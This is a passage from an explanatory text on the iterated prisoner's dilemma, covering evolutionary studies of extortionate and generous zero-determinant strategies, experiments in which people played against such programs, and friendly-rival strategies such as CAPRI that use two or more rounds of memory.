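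Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such populations in general. In their simulations, people copy each other's strategies and are more likely to copy someone who earns more. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer has a better chance of taking over a population of *N* players than 1/*N*, the chance it would have by luck alone. When differences in payoff only weakly affect who copies whom, the robust zero-determinant strategies are all mildly generous. The user's shortfall must be larger than the opponent's, but at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) times as large. This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows, so GEN-2 is just over it.

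Stewart and Plotkin also let populations evolve among all memory-one strategies. Except when very small, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, and less time near extortionate ones than chance would predict. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) had already shown that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013), extortion in large populations is a temporary stage that helps them move from selfish strategies to generous ones.

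These results are consistent with Press and Dyson's, which concern an extortionist who faces one opponent and never changes strategy. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the online discussion that a strategy that succeeds in a population increasingly meets copies of itself, and extortion does poorly against itself.

### Experiments with people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty German biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing that their partner was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The table gives each program's average payoff per round in cents. The guaranteed payoff and the average against a fully cooperative partner are calculated for an endless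 game.

| Program | Guarantee | If the person always cooperates | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion, factor 3** | 10 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| **Extortion, factor 1.5** | 10 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| **Generosity, factor 1.5** | 8.6 | 30 | 23.5 |
| **Generosity, factor 3** | 6.9 | 30 | 23.7 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than their partners, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs, which earned less than their own partners. The generous programs had weaker guarantees, but this rarely mattered because people cooperated with them 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34.2 per cent for the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

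Against the greedier program, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that people refused to cooperate only because they hadn't had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their choices. Some may also have hoped that their partner would relent, which was reasonable because they did not know they were playing against a fixed program.

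Later experiments show that the result depends on the conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion can earn more after all. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played each other, and those who behaved like extortionists again earned less from the game than those who behaved generously, but a €10 bonus for outscoring the partner made extortion pay. Partners kept defecting in protest, but the extortionists did not become more cooperative.

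Power over the partner can have the same effect as a bonus. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a treatment in which one player could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortionists. They averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 averaged 22.1.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts led to a breakdown of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, extortion met by unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium. Colin is making a best reply, but Rowena could earn 5 instead of 3.73 by always defecting.

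### Cooperating without ever being outscored

GEN-2 cooperates reliably when both players use it, but other strategies can outscore it. Tit for tat can't be outscored in the long run, but mistakes disrupt its cooperation. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, asked whether one strategy could avoid both weaknesses. They call a strategy a partner if two players using it cooperate fully, and if any opponent who pushes its user's average payoff below R also averages less than R. They call it a rival if no opponent can average more than the player using it. A friendly rival is both a partner and a rival, even when players occasionally make the wrong move.

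A friendly rival must forgive a mistaken defection and punish a deliberate one, without knowing which is which. Murase and Baek counted the friendly rivals among strategies that never randomise. No strategy that remembers only one round qualifies. With two rounds of memory, 8 of the 65,536 possible strategies do. With three rounds, a supercomputer search found about 7 trillion, roughly one in every 2.6 million.

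A friendly rival also gets at least the security level in the long run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players' average payoffs add up to at least 2, and a player who is never outscored gets at least half of that, which is the security level of 1.

Murase and Baek picked out one strategy that people can follow. They call it CAPRI, after its five rules:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
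- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a defection once, then return to cooperating.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Suppose Rowena and Colin both use CAPRI and she defects by mistake. In the next round she cooperates while he punishes her by defecting, and after that both cooperate again. Each earns 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. Rowena accepts the punishment because she remembers that she defected first, whereas with tit for tat she would have answered it with another defection.

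CAPRI still depends on the other player to recover from a mistake. If Colin plays tit for tat and defects once by mistake, he does not accept the punishment in the way CAPRI requires. The fifth rule then applies, and four rounds after his mistake both players are defecting in every round. Rowena averages 1 until another mistake happens to restart cooperation. Murase and Baek's simulations were more favourable to CAPRI, because successful strategies could spread and play against copies of themselves. CAPRI did well across a wide range of population sizes, payoffs and error rates.

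Researchers have since looked for other uses of a longer memory. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out which strategies are partners among those that respond only to the opponent's last few moves. In their simulations, longer memory raised cooperation only if players tracked the order of those moves, not just the number of defections. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a strategy with a two-round memory, found by machine learning, that outperforms many others head to head and also raises cooperation when it enters a mixed population.

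In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), simulated populations of 1,000 players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in almost every game tested. Players who remembered one round fell short in some games where the best outcome is to take turns defecting. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not one of these games.
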